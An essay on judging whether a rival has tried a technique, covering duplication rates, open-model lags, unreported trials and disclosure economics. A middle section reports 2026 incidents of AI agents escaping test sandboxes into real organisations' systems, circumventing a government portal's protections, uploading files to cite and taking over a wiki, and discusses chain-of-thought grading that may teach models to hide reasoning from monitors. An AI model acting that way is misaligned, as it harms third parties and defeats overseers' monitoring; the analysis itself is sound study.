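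Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used a record that most fields lack. Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, must deposit each structure in a shared database, the Protein Data Bank, before a journal will publish it. The database normally keeps the structure confidential for two to six months, until the paper comes out. Another team that deposits the same structure during those months must have finished its work before it could see the first team's result.

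Hill and Stein treated proteins as the same if the database grouped them as at least 50% similar in amino acid sequence. They found 1,611 races of this kind between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or 5%. Only 5.6% of the races had three or more teams.

One race was between Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine. The Leiden team collected its data in February 2012, seven months before the Irvine team. But the Irvine team deposited its structure first, on 27 March 2013, and the Leiden team deposited a nearly identical one a week later. For eleven weeks both structures were in the same database, but neither team could see the other's. While a journal was reviewing their paper, the Leiden scientists learned that they had lost.

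Across different methods, the rates range from about 0.02% to 5.6%, partly because each method counts something different as a duplicate.

| Population | What counted as a duplicate | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Academics surveyed in 1966 | Someone else reached the result of the current project first | About 2.5% of projects |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Two teams finished before either result was public | 5% of projects |
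| Papers on evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | More than one paper introduced the same lasting technical term in the same year | 5.6% of new terms |
| Papers in the medical database PubMed | Other papers repeatedly cited the two together in one bracket | Under 0.04% of papers |
| US patents, decisions from 1998–2014 | The patent office had to decide who invented something first | About 0.02% of granted applications |

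New Things Under the Sun gives 2–3% as a more realistic estimate than 5.6% for evolutionary medicine, because the count includes authors who used their own new term in two papers. The PubMed figure is too low because the method can't detect a duplicate unless both papers have at least five citations, and many papers never get that many.

These rates can't replace the 0.8 in the three-part example because they leave out rivals that had the idea and tested it without success. They count only groups that had the idea, were able and willing to pursue it, succeeded, and in most cases published at nearly the same time as someone else. The rates are more useful as a warning against assuming that a competitor must be just behind. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to estimate the chance that a competitor would publish first after they had submitted a paper. The average estimate was 27%,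 nine times the measured chance of about 3%.

### Why time and value change the rate

The longer people have been able to think of an idea, the more chance a rival has had to reach it. New Things Under the Sun calculates that if there is a 2–3% chance each year that somebody else publishes a given result, the chance that nobody else publishes it within twenty years is 54–67%. This assumes that the annual chance stays constant and that a project takes one year. If 2–3% is instead the chance over a two-year project, the chance that nobody else publishes the result rises to 74–82%.

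Later rediscovery is hard to measure directly because people usually stop looking for something once they learn that someone has found it. New Things Under the Sun makes a rough estimate from the number of new patent applications that examiners reject because an older patent covers the same ground. It estimates that inventors later reinvent up to 8% of patented inventions over a decade, but puts little weight on this number. Some rejected applicants may have copied the older patent, and other inventors who could have reinvented it probably searched the records and gave up.

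Groups that can't read each other's work also drift towards different subjects. During the First World War, scientists on each side largely lost access to the other side's journals. The share of their citations that went to enemy papers fell by 85%, and the two sides' paper titles became less alike each year. Something similar happened in mathematics during the Cold War. After it ended, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem he had failed to solve for twenty years to a Soviet colleague, and found that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on problems of that kind. Isolation therefore makes a rival less likely to be doing the same thing, even as it makes the rival's work harder to see. An outsider who reasons that a secretive rival "must have thought of this by now" should ask how much the two groups have been reading in common.

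All of this concerns a typical result. A rival is much more likely to duplicate one that looks valuable in advance. In another study, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only facts scientists could have known before starting. The more promising proteins drew far more teams. The most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

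If the annual chance of duplication is 10% instead of 2–3%, the chance that nobody else finds the result within twenty years falls to 12%. The 10% rate, which New Things Under the Sun uses as an illustration, seems a better starting point for a technique that everyone in a field expects to be profitable. The lower rates better suit an idea whose importance becomes clear only after somebody has made it work. The outsider has to judge how valuable the technique looked to the rival at the time, which is difficult once she has seen it succeed.

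### Two very different rates for software flaws

People who hunt for software flaws often search the same code for the same kind of mistake, so one might expect them to duplicate each other's finds more often than scientists do. Governments have a reason to want to know how often this happens. An intelligence agency that finds a vulnerability (a flaw that lets an attacker manipulate a computer) can keep it secret and use it, but if a hostile group is likely to find the same flaw, secrecy leaves the agency's own citizens exposed.

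In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained private data on more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Each exploit was a program that took advantage of a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw with no publicly available fix. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of a given stockpile of these vulnerabilities within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied more than 2,600 vulnerabilities reported to software developers and put the rate of rediscovery at 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system.

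Much of the difference comes from what each study could observe. Ablon and Bogart could count a collision only when the flaw became public, so a flaw that a foreign agency had also found and kept quiet would still have appeared undiscovered in their data. Herr and colleagues counted a flaw as rediscovered when two different parties reported it, so they also missed anyone who found a flaw and didn't report it. Neither study can measure how much two secret stockpiles overlap, which is what an agency would most like to know.

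The people searching were different too. Many companies pay a bounty to anyone who reports a flaw, which draws many people to the same popular products. Herr and colleagues point out that an intelligence agency can use awkward flaws that less capable groups would pass over. The agency is therefore less likely to find the same flaws as those groups.

The chance of rediscovery also depends on the period covered. CyberScoop reports that the 5.7% in the RAND study falls to 0.87% over 90 days and rises to 40% over 14 years. These figures don't follow a constant annual rate, because 5.7% a year would give 56% after 14 years. One likely reason is that others soon find the easy flaws, leaving the hard ones. In the other study, more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. A new tool or a newly interesting piece of code may lead several people to the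 same flaw at once. Two teams found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years.

Finally, the answer depends on how duplicates are counted. Herr and colleagues first published higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, then lowered them after finding that some Chrome records counted as duplicates were repeat reports from one person or automatic entries from Google's testing software. Anyone who uses a rediscovery rate as a prior should first check that the duplicates came from different discoverers.

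### One rival or any rival?

Almost all the rates above describe the chance that *somebody* duplicated a result. The chance that one particular competitor did so is smaller. If a laboratory has a 3% chance of losing a race to publish a protein structure, and ten rivals are equally likely to beat it, its chance of losing to a particular one is about 0.3%.

To calculate the chance that at least one rival has tried a technique from each rival's individual chance, we have to assume how correlated their choices are. Suppose there are five rivals and each has a 0.1 chance of having tried it. If their choices are independent, the chance that none of them tried it is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so the chance that at least one did is 0.41. If they all make the same choice, the chance is 0.1, since either all five tried it or none did. The chance could be as high as 0.5 if each rival avoids whatever another has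 started.

Competitors' decisions are usually partly correlated, because they read the same papers, buy the same equipment and answer to the same regulators. For example, there might be a 0.2 chance that a shared event, such as a striking conference talk, draws the field's attention to the technique. If it does, each rival tries the technique with probability 0.5. If it doesn't, nobody tries. Each rival still has a 0.1 chance of trying it overall, but the chance that at least one of five rivals tried it is 0.19, less than half what it would be if they were independent.

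Correlation also affects what the outsider should conclude if she learns of one attempt. If the rivals are independent, that attempt doesn't change her estimates for the others. In the conference talk example, one confirmed attempt means the talk must have taken place, so her estimate for each of the other four rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

The decision determines which of the two probabilities she needs. A group that wants to avoid repeating a failed experiment needs the probability that anyone has run it. A group that justifies a risky test by saying a specific competitor has already done it needs evidence about that competitor, not just a high chance that somebody has done it. With five independent rivals, even proof that at least one of them tried would raise the probability for any particular rival only to 0.24.

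### How quickly AI developers catch up

Researchers regularly measure how long one group of AI developers takes to match another's results. Most of these comparisons are between open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and closed models, which people can use only through the developer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January.

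Epoch combines scores from many tests into a single capability index. For each day between 1 January and 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, an open model could count as having caught up even if its score was slightly lower. Requiring a strictly higher score increases the average lag to six months. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of about three months.

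The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which compares models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026 by the Chinese developer Z.ai, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On the simulated attacks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, has two later results, including one for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

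| Published | What the tests measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026, Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| July 2026, AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026, Epoch AI | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026, Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The tests in the table differ, so it doesn't show that the gap is widening. On its own tests, AISI found that the gap had narrowed since 2025, when it was between 6 and 10 months. It also warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

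The real lags are probably longer than these, for two reasons. First, open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Second, the lags are measured from a closed model's release, which can be well after its developer first had it. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement, and Epoch AI notes that closed developers sometimes don't release their most capable models at all.

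The lag between two closed developers may be much shorter. In the scores behind Epoch's May analysis, the best listed models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all fell between 155 and 160, with overlapping margins of error, while open models trailed the leader by 8 points on average. The chance that a closed rival with a similar score can test a new training technique is probably close to 1, unless the technique needs something unusual.

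### The same result by a different route

Catch-up times are evidence about a rival's ability, but much weaker evidence that it used a particular technique, because there are usually several ways to reach the same score. A developer can train its model on a competitor's outputs, which is called distillation and can pass on an ability without the method that produced it. It can also hire the competitor's staff, use more data or computing power, or train for longer.

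noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on a large body of text. Nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed this. If it is true, anyone who inferred from the higher scores that Z.ai had adopted a new architecture, such as recurrent depth, would have been wrong.

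The likelihood ratio shows how much a matching result should count. Suppose the company from earlier, with a 0.17 chance of having tried the risky technique, now matches the score of a model known to use it. If the company would have matched that score with probability 0.8 using the technique and 0.6 by other means, the ratio is only 1.33, and the probability that it tried the technique rises to 0.21. If other means would have worked with probability 0.05, the ratio is 16 and the probability rises to 0.76. So an outsider has to find out how well the alternatives work before treating a rival's success as evidence that it used the technique. A rival that falls short of the score may also have tried the technique and failed to make it work.

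## How often do attempts go unreported, and for how long?

The reporting probabilities in the examples so far, such as 0.3 and 0.9, were invented, and so was the average lag of six months. Measuring a real reporting probability requires a full list of attempts, including unpublished ones. Such lists are rare, and the best come from funders and regulators, who learned of each study whether or not it was later published.

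### Survey experiments with a complete list

Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a programme sponsored by the US National Science Foundation, runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. Researchers propose the experiments, and TESS accepts those that pass review by other academics. In *Publication bias in the social sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) followed up the 221 studies in the programme since 2002. According to BITSS's *New Study Sheds Light on File Drawer Problem*, they found working papers for most of the unpublished experiments and asked the researchers what had happened to the rest.

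About half of the studies were published, but the rate depended heavily on the result. EASE's *Publication bias in social sciences* (2014) gives publication rates of about 60% for studies with strong results and 20% for those with null results, which show no clear effect.

Most of the difference arose before any journal was involved. Malhotra told the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science that a null result made an experiment 40 percentage points less likely to be published and 60 points less likely even to be written up. For an outsider, an unwritten experiment is worse than a rejected paper, because a rejected paper leaves a draft that its author might send to anyone who asks.

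However, an outsider who searches hard can also find working papers, and so learn of more attempts than appear in journals. The share of TESS studies that such a person could have discovered is therefore at least the publication rate.

TESS also requires samples large enough to detect a reasonable effect, so small samples alone don't explain the null results. Franco and colleagues accept that these experiments aren't a random sample of social science, but they doubt that the bias is milder elsewhere. Academics who run opinion surveys rarely have a commercial secret to protect, so most of the unreported results were probably left out because nobody was interested in writing up a dull result. An outsider who looks only for motives to conceal would miss these cases.

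### Drug trials that the regulator had already seen

Drug companies have far more money at stake. When they apply to sell a drug in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews their trials, including the unfavourable ones. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner's team used the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, covering 12,564 patients, as the full list of trials and searched the medical literature for matching papers.

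According to the published papers, 94% of the trials had positive results, but the FDA judged only 51% to be positive. Medical Xpress (2008) reports that the companies published all but one of the positive trials. Of the 36 trials that were not positive, 33, involving 5,212 patients, were either never published or published as if they had been positive.

The earlier calculations treated an attempt as either reported or hidden, but a trial can also be presented as positive when the FDA judged otherwise. An outsider could then know that a company had run the trial and still be wrong about how it went. Similarly, if a competitor announces that it has tested a risky technique successfully, an outsider may learn that the test took place without learning whether it worked.

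Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) published an update under the same title, covering newer antidepressants. They counted a trial as transparently published if it had a journal article whose conclusion agreed with the FDA's.

| Attempts on the full list | Favourable result | Unfavourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey experiments funded by TESS | About 60% published | 20% published |
| Trials of older antidepressants | All but one published | 3 of 36 (8%) published with that result |
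| Trials of newer antidepressants | 15 of 15 transparently published | 7 of 15 (47%) transparently published |

Reporting of unfavourable trials therefore seems to have improved a great deal. The journals also exaggerated the benefit of the newer drugs by half as much as they had for older drugs. On a standard scale of how far a drug outperforms a placebo, Turner and colleagues found a benefit of 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files, a gap of 0.05. But 30 trials of one class of drug are a small basis for a trend. The odds of transparent publication were 35 times higher for positive trials than for negative ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 693.

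### Asking scientists what they withhold

No funder or regulator records everything that happens in an ordinary laboratory, so researchers have to ask the scientists. David Blumenthal, a health policy specialist at Massachusetts General Hospital, led several of the best-known surveys. In one published in 1997, 410 life scientists said they had held back results. Of these, 28% said they did so to delay the publication of undesired results, according to *Witholding Information* (Krimsky, 2018). In the same survey, 9% of respondents said they had refused to share results or materials with other university scientists in the previous three years.

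Blumenthal (1997) concluded that withholding was not widespread but was more common among the most productive and entrepreneurial academics. These academics are probably the closest university equivalent to the staff of a competitive company.

His colleague Eric Campbell then surveyed 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists at the 100 American universities with the most government health research funding. Among geneticists who had asked other academics for information, data or materials behind published findings, 47% had been refused at least once in three years, according to Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002). In a later analysis, apparently of the same survey, Blumenthal found that 44% of geneticists and 32% of other life scientists admitted withholding data. HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research* adds that those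 who withheld data were more likely to have industry ties beyond research funding.

The 9% and 44% figures come from different questions, so the difference between them doesn't show that secrecy rose. The 9% counts only people who refused to share with other university scientists.

People may also under-report their own secrecy. In a 2003 companion survey of 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists*, 23.0% said they had been refused material connected with published research, while only 7.9% said they had refused another academic's request about their own published work. The gap may have other causes, since one secretive laboratory can refuse many people, and senior scientists outside the survey may have done most of the refusing.

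These percentages measure how many scientists withheld something at least once, not how likely an attempt is to be reported. A scientist who ran fifty experiments and hid one counts the same as one who hid forty-nine. The surveys do show that an outsider who asks a direct question, even about published work, often gets no answer.

### How long the AI incidents of 2026 stayed hidden

AI developers disclosed a series of incidents in 2026 that give some evidence about the reporting lag. In each case below, an AI agent (a model that can act on its own by browsing websites or running programs) did something online that its developer had not intended. Because these were accidents, they are not evidence about any developer's willingness to try a risky technique on purpose.

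On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. It told the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July.

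All three intrusions had happened during hacking exercises run with an outside testing company, Irregular. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets on a sealed network, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. The intrusions involved 6 of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. The two victims Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions. If OpenAI's announcement hadn't prompted the search, the intrusions might have stayed unknown to everyone, including Anthropic.

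Google confirmed on Friday 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into the systems of three companies during Irregular's tests in May, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google had known since July but spoke publicly only after The Wall Street Journal reported the story, as The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* notes. Google held that it did not need to disclose the incidents because Gemini's safety mechanisms had stopped the model, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*.

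*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular said the breaches at Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were all part of the same issue, and that it had told the relevant developers in late July. Anthropic and Google therefore learned of similar accidents at about the same time, which allows an unusually direct comparison. Anthropic published within a week, while Google took seven weeks more and might never have disclosed its accident without the newspaper. Because the four breaches had a common cause, the companies' disclosures are much weaker evidence about the usual lag than disclosures of four unrelated incidents would be.

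The third case involved an OpenAI agent researching medical spending. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), it got around the protections on a Medicare statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, a government agency. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs, according to documents later tabled in the Australian parliament and reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. On 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, OpenAI emailed an address the agency uses for security tips from the public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*.

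The email then went unread for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the incident on 19 September, and the public learned of it on 23 September, when he spoke about it in New York. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes his complaint that OpenAI had taken "way too long". A victim who learns of an attempt may also keep it quiet. Services Australia's head of information security wrote in a text message that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent.

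| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Total lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Gemini, three companies | May | July | 18 September | 3½ to 4½ months |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 23 September | 97 days |

Some lags were longer. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, included six reports of models behaving in unintended ways. In one of these cases, from October 2025, a model couldn't find the information it needed during a test, so it uploaded a file to the internet and cited that, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The public learned of this about eleven months later. In another case, from April 2026, an agent shared files with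 other agents over the public internet, which became public after about five months.

Under its framework, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. It set no fixed time for complex cases, which include those that affect a third party. This would explain why the Medicare intrusion wasn't among the six reports even though OpenAI had emailed the agency six days earlier.

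Any such process still depends on what a company considers worth reporting. Reuters revealed in early September that OpenAI knew its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and chose not to disclose it. The company said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

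### Why disclosed cases make the lag look too short

These lags average about four or five months, but that is almost certainly too low an estimate of how long news of an incident takes to come out. An incident from August can be on the list in September only if its lag was a month or less. Recent incidents with long lags are missing because nobody outside has heard of them yet. Statisticians call this right truncation.

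Suppose a company makes two attempts at the end of every month. News of one always takes two months to come out and news of the other always takes ten, so the true average lag is six months. At the end of the twelfth month, outsiders know of ten attempts with the short lag but only two with the long lag, from the first and second months. The average lag of the twelve known attempts is (10 × 2 + 2 × 10)/12, or about 3.3 months, and the other twelve attempts are still hidden.

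The error is larger when the period is short. The next table is based on the assumptions that attempts happen at a steady rate, that all of them eventually become known, and that lags follow the earlier model's exponential curve, with a true average of six months.

| Months since the first attempt | Share of attempts known so far | Average lag of the known attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 37% | 1.7 months |
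| 12 | 57% | 2.9 months |
| 24 | 75% | 4.2 months |
| 60 | 90% | 5.3 months |

If attempts happen at a steady rate, counting each known case W/(W − t) times corrects the average, where W is the length of the period and t is the lag, both in months. This works because only a fraction (W − t)/W of attempts with that lag become known before the period ends. In the example with two attempts a month, each ten-month case counts six times and each two-month case counts 1.2 times, which gives twelve of each and restores the true average of six months.

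The correction can't account for attempts that take longer than the whole period to emerge. If the company also made a third attempt every month that emerged only after twenty months, or never, the first year's list would contain no sign of those attempts.

The 2026 incidents also violate the assumption of a steady rate, because they came out together after one accident in July prompted searches through old records. An incident's age when such a search finds it depends on when the search took place, so it is weak evidence of how long the developer would otherwise have stayed silent. For Anthropic, the three months or more before the search and the week after it are therefore quite different kinds of delay.

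### Attempts that the developer didn't know it had made

Anthropic's search also shows that a developer can be unaware of its own attempts. This can happen with training techniques as well as break-ins. The clearest example concerns the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers.

Developers read chains of thought, or have other software read them, to catch a model that is planning something harmful. This works only if the model writes down the reasoning that would reveal the plan. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at many tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can see the chain of thought, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good and leave out anything that would worry a reader. OpenAI avoids penalising bad reasoning during this training to keep its monitoring useful.

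On 8 May 2026 OpenAI announced, in a post that co-founder Brockman (2026) reposted, that it had found "a limited amount of accidental CoT [chain of thought] grading" that had affected models already released. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw OpenAI's full analysis before publication, assessed it in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI had built a system to detect this kind of mistake and run it over past training. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI found that a grader with access to the chain of thought had scored 1.5% of the attempts.

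Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, disclosed a similar mistake. A technical error had given the company's scoring code access to the chains of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error was confined to operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so customers used an affected model for about two months before they could have known.

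Before these discoveries, an employee of either company could have said in good faith that it did not grade chains of thought in reinforcement learning, and would have been wrong. The reporting probability therefore has a part that the earlier sections left out:

reporting probability = P(developer knows) × P(it discloses, if it knows) × P(the outsider hears, if it discloses)

For a deliberate attempt, the first term is close to 1. If the other two are 0.8 and 0.9, the reporting probability is about 0.72. If the developer would notice only half of its accidental attempts, the reporting probability for those is 0.36. A developer can honestly deny an attempt it never noticed, so the outsider should ask whether the rival has searched its records, and how.

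A competitor would have a weak argument if it claimed that training on chains of thought must be safe because two developers did it by accident and nothing went wrong. Accidents make poor experiments. OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant, a related model, without the mistake and saw no change in its score for how easy the model is to monitor, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also found no substantial damage in separate experiments, all but one of which exposed more training samples to this pressure than any released model had received.

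Redwood's reviewer estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. He still gave about a 3% chance that the training had taught them to stop mentioning misaligned goals or other worrying things. He objected that different features of the reasoning may change at different speeds, and that OpenAI hadn't tested for rare admissions of this kind. Anthropic drew no firm conclusion about its own models, but considers it plausible that the error affected their ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

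### Which of these rates apply to a competitive laboratory?

Groups report failures less often than successes, and this is the finding most likely to carry over. It holds for drug companies as well as for academics with nothing to sell, so it probably doesn't depend on a single motive. It can still reverse when successes are easier to hide than failures.

These percentages don't transfer well to companies. Academics need publications for their careers and still published only 20% of their null results. Company researchers have less to gain from publishing, so 20% looks more like a maximum than a typical rate for failed private experiments that harm nobody outside the company. If failures are reported that rarely, the absence of a report should barely lower the estimated probability that a rival tried and failed. No one has a complete list of an AI developer's internal experiments to check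 this rate against.

The 47% figure for newer antidepressants is an even worse guide. Those companies knew that the FDA held the results and that researchers could compare its files with the journals. When a developer tests a new training method internally, there is usually no regulator holding results that researchers could check, although some developers have confidential reporting duties. Blumenthal's surveys suggest more secrecy where commercial ties are stronger, but they can't be converted into a rate of unreported attempts.

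The lags of three to eleven months probably also understate how long a deliberate experiment would go unreported. The developer would know about it immediately, so there would be no delay before discovery, but there would be no victim to notify and perhaps nothing for a journalist to find. An outsider who has heard nothing about a suspected experiment for three months has therefore learned very little about whether it happened. Nobody can say from this evidence how long she would have to wait before the lack of a report became a good reason to doubt it.

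The 1.5% and 8% figures are shares of the training for particular models, not the chance that a developer makes the mistake. The two known cases come from companies that found the mistake and published it, so we can't estimate that chance from them either. But they show that a company with a firm policy against a technique can still use it by accident when one wrong setting is enough. For a technique that takes months of deliberate engineering, such as a new model architecture, the chance of an accidental attempt is close to zero.

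## When does a rival gain by disclosing an attempt, and when by hiding it?

An outsider who can't measure how often a private laboratory reports its experiments can still ask what the laboratory would gain or lose by reporting one. Economists have studied this question since the early 1980s, starting with an argument that a firm can hide almost nothing.

### The unravelling argument

The economist Sanford Grossman published one version of the argument in 1981. Another version, in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), concerns a salesman who has data on his product that the buyer lacks. He may withhold any of the data but can't misreport them, because the buyer could check his claims in a demonstration or because the law forbids false advertising. If disclosure also costs nothing and the buyer notices when something is missing, the buyer should assume that any withheld information is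 very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

Suppose, for example, that many firms have tested the same technique, and everyone knows they have. Each firm's result is a number, and the results are spread evenly from 0 (useless) to 1 (excellent). Anyone can verify a published result, and every firm wants outsiders to rate its result as highly as possible.

1. If all the firms stay silent, outsiders rate each of them at the average, 0.5. That underrates every firm with a result above 0.5, so those firms publish.
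2. The firms that are still silent now have results between 0 and 0.5, so outsiders rate them at 0.25. Every firm above 0.25 publishes.
3. Outsiders now rate the silent firms at 0.125, and every firm above 0.125 publishes.

After ten rounds, only firms with results below about 0.001 are still silent. More generally, if all firms below some level x stay silent, outsiders rate them at x/2, and a firm just below x would gain by publishing. This holds for any x above 0, so only a firm with the worst possible result has no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling. The rounds are steps in reasoning, so firms that work through the whole argument will publish at once.

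If research worked like this, the reporting probability would be close to 1 and silence would almost prove that nobody had tried. The older antidepressant trials show that research often doesn't work this way. Doctors reading the journals could not tell that any trials were missing, so they had no reason to take the silence as a sign of bad results.

### When outsiders don't know whether there is a result

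In 1985 Ronald Dye modelled firms that may have nothing to report. *With a Grain of Salt* (2023) explains his main insight, that managers with bad information can pretend to have none because investors don't know which managers are informed. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose quality tests are occasionally inconclusive. He announces a good result and keeps quiet about a bad one, so the buyer can't tell whether his silence means the result was bad or inconclusive.

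Suppose that 100 firms have tested the technique and another 100 haven't. Outsiders would rate a firm that they knew to be untested at 0.5, since its result could fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Let x be the result below which firms stay silent. The silent firms are then:

- the 100 firms with no result, whose average rating is 0.5 and whose ratings add up to 50;
- 100x firms with a result below x, whose average is x/2 and whose results add up to 50x².

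Outsiders can't tell these firms apart, so they rate every silent firm at the overall average, (50 + 50x²)/(100 + 100x). A firm whose result is exactly x must do equally well by publishing or by staying silent, which is the condition *The Kind of Silence* (2022) uses to derive Dye's threshold. Therefore:

x = (1 + x²)/(2 + 2x)

Multiplying both sides by 2 + 2x gives 2x + 2x² = 1 + x², or x² + 2x − 1 = 0. The positive solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. So 41 of the firms with a result keep it to themselves and 59 publish.

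Unravelling stops at 0.41 because the untested firms keep the silent group's average up. But outsiders rate these firms at 0.41 when they deserve 0.5, and the firms cannot prove that they never ran the test.

The threshold depends on how many firms have a result. If s is the square root of the share of firms without one, the threshold is s/(1 + s), and the share of silent firms that are hiding a result is 1 − s.

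| Firms that have a result | Results that stay hidden | Chance that a firm with a result publishes it | Silent firms that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Below 0.49 | 51% | 5% |
| 50% | Below 0.41 | 59% | 29% |
| 90% | Below 0.24 | 76% | 68% |
| 99% | Below 0.09 | 91% | 90% |

The third column is the reporting probability, which earlier calculations treated as separate from the prior. Here it rises with the prior, because a firm gains less from keeping quiet when everyone suspects it has run the test. An outsider who thinks an attempt very likely should therefore expect the firm to disclose a decent result if it got one, and should be more suspicious if it discloses nothing. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) also argues that, for a given threshold, someone's silence is more likely to be concealment when they are more likely to be informed.

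News about one firm can raise suspicion of others. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 gave outsiders more reason to wonder whether other developers had had similar accidents. On this model, that should have made those developers more willing to disclose any accidents of their own, but Google's long silence shows that suspicion alone was not enough.

Outsiders must also have thought of a technique before they can suspect a rival of hiding an attempt at it. If nobody else has considered the technique, no one will think less of the rival for staying silent.

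### When telling has a price

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model still assumes that every firm has a result, but adds a cost of publishing it. The cost could be an independent check, staff time, or information that helps competitors. Suppose results are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and publishing costs 0.1 on the same scale. A firm at the threshold x gets x − 0.1 by publishing and x/2 by staying silent. These are equal when x is 0.2, so a fifth of firms stay silent. A cost of 0.3 raises the threshold to 0.6, and at 0.5 or more nobody publishes. Outsiders in this model know that every silent firm is hiding a result, but they can't penalize silence enough to make those firms publish.

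Real firms often face both obstacles. If half of them have a result and publishing costs 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.41 to 0.52.

An outsider may be able to tell which obstacle matters more from how disclosure changes with uncertainty. Greater uncertainty leads to less disclosure in the version of Dye's model in *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026), but to more in Verrecchia's model. The arithmetic above suggests that disclosure rises in Verrecchia's model because, when results can differ more widely, a fixed cost of publishing matters less relative to what a good firm stands to gain.

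A fixed cost also implies that the best results are always published, which is doubtful for a technique that competitors could copy, since they would most like to copy the best one. Suppose that publishing costs 0.1 for results up to 0.8 but 0.6 for excellent results, those above 0.8. Whether excellent firms publish then depends on what outsiders expect. If outsiders expect them to publish, they value a silent firm at only 0.1. Excellent firms do publish, because they get at least 0.2 by doing so. If outsiders expect excellent firms to be secretive, they value a silent firm at 0.44. Excellent firms then stay silent, because they would get at most 0.4 by publishing. Firms with results below 0.54 stay silent too, so only the moderately good ones publish. Since either expectation can be self-fulfilling, a field's customs about secrecy may matter as much as the quality of its results, and an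 outsider can't assume that a silent rival has failed.

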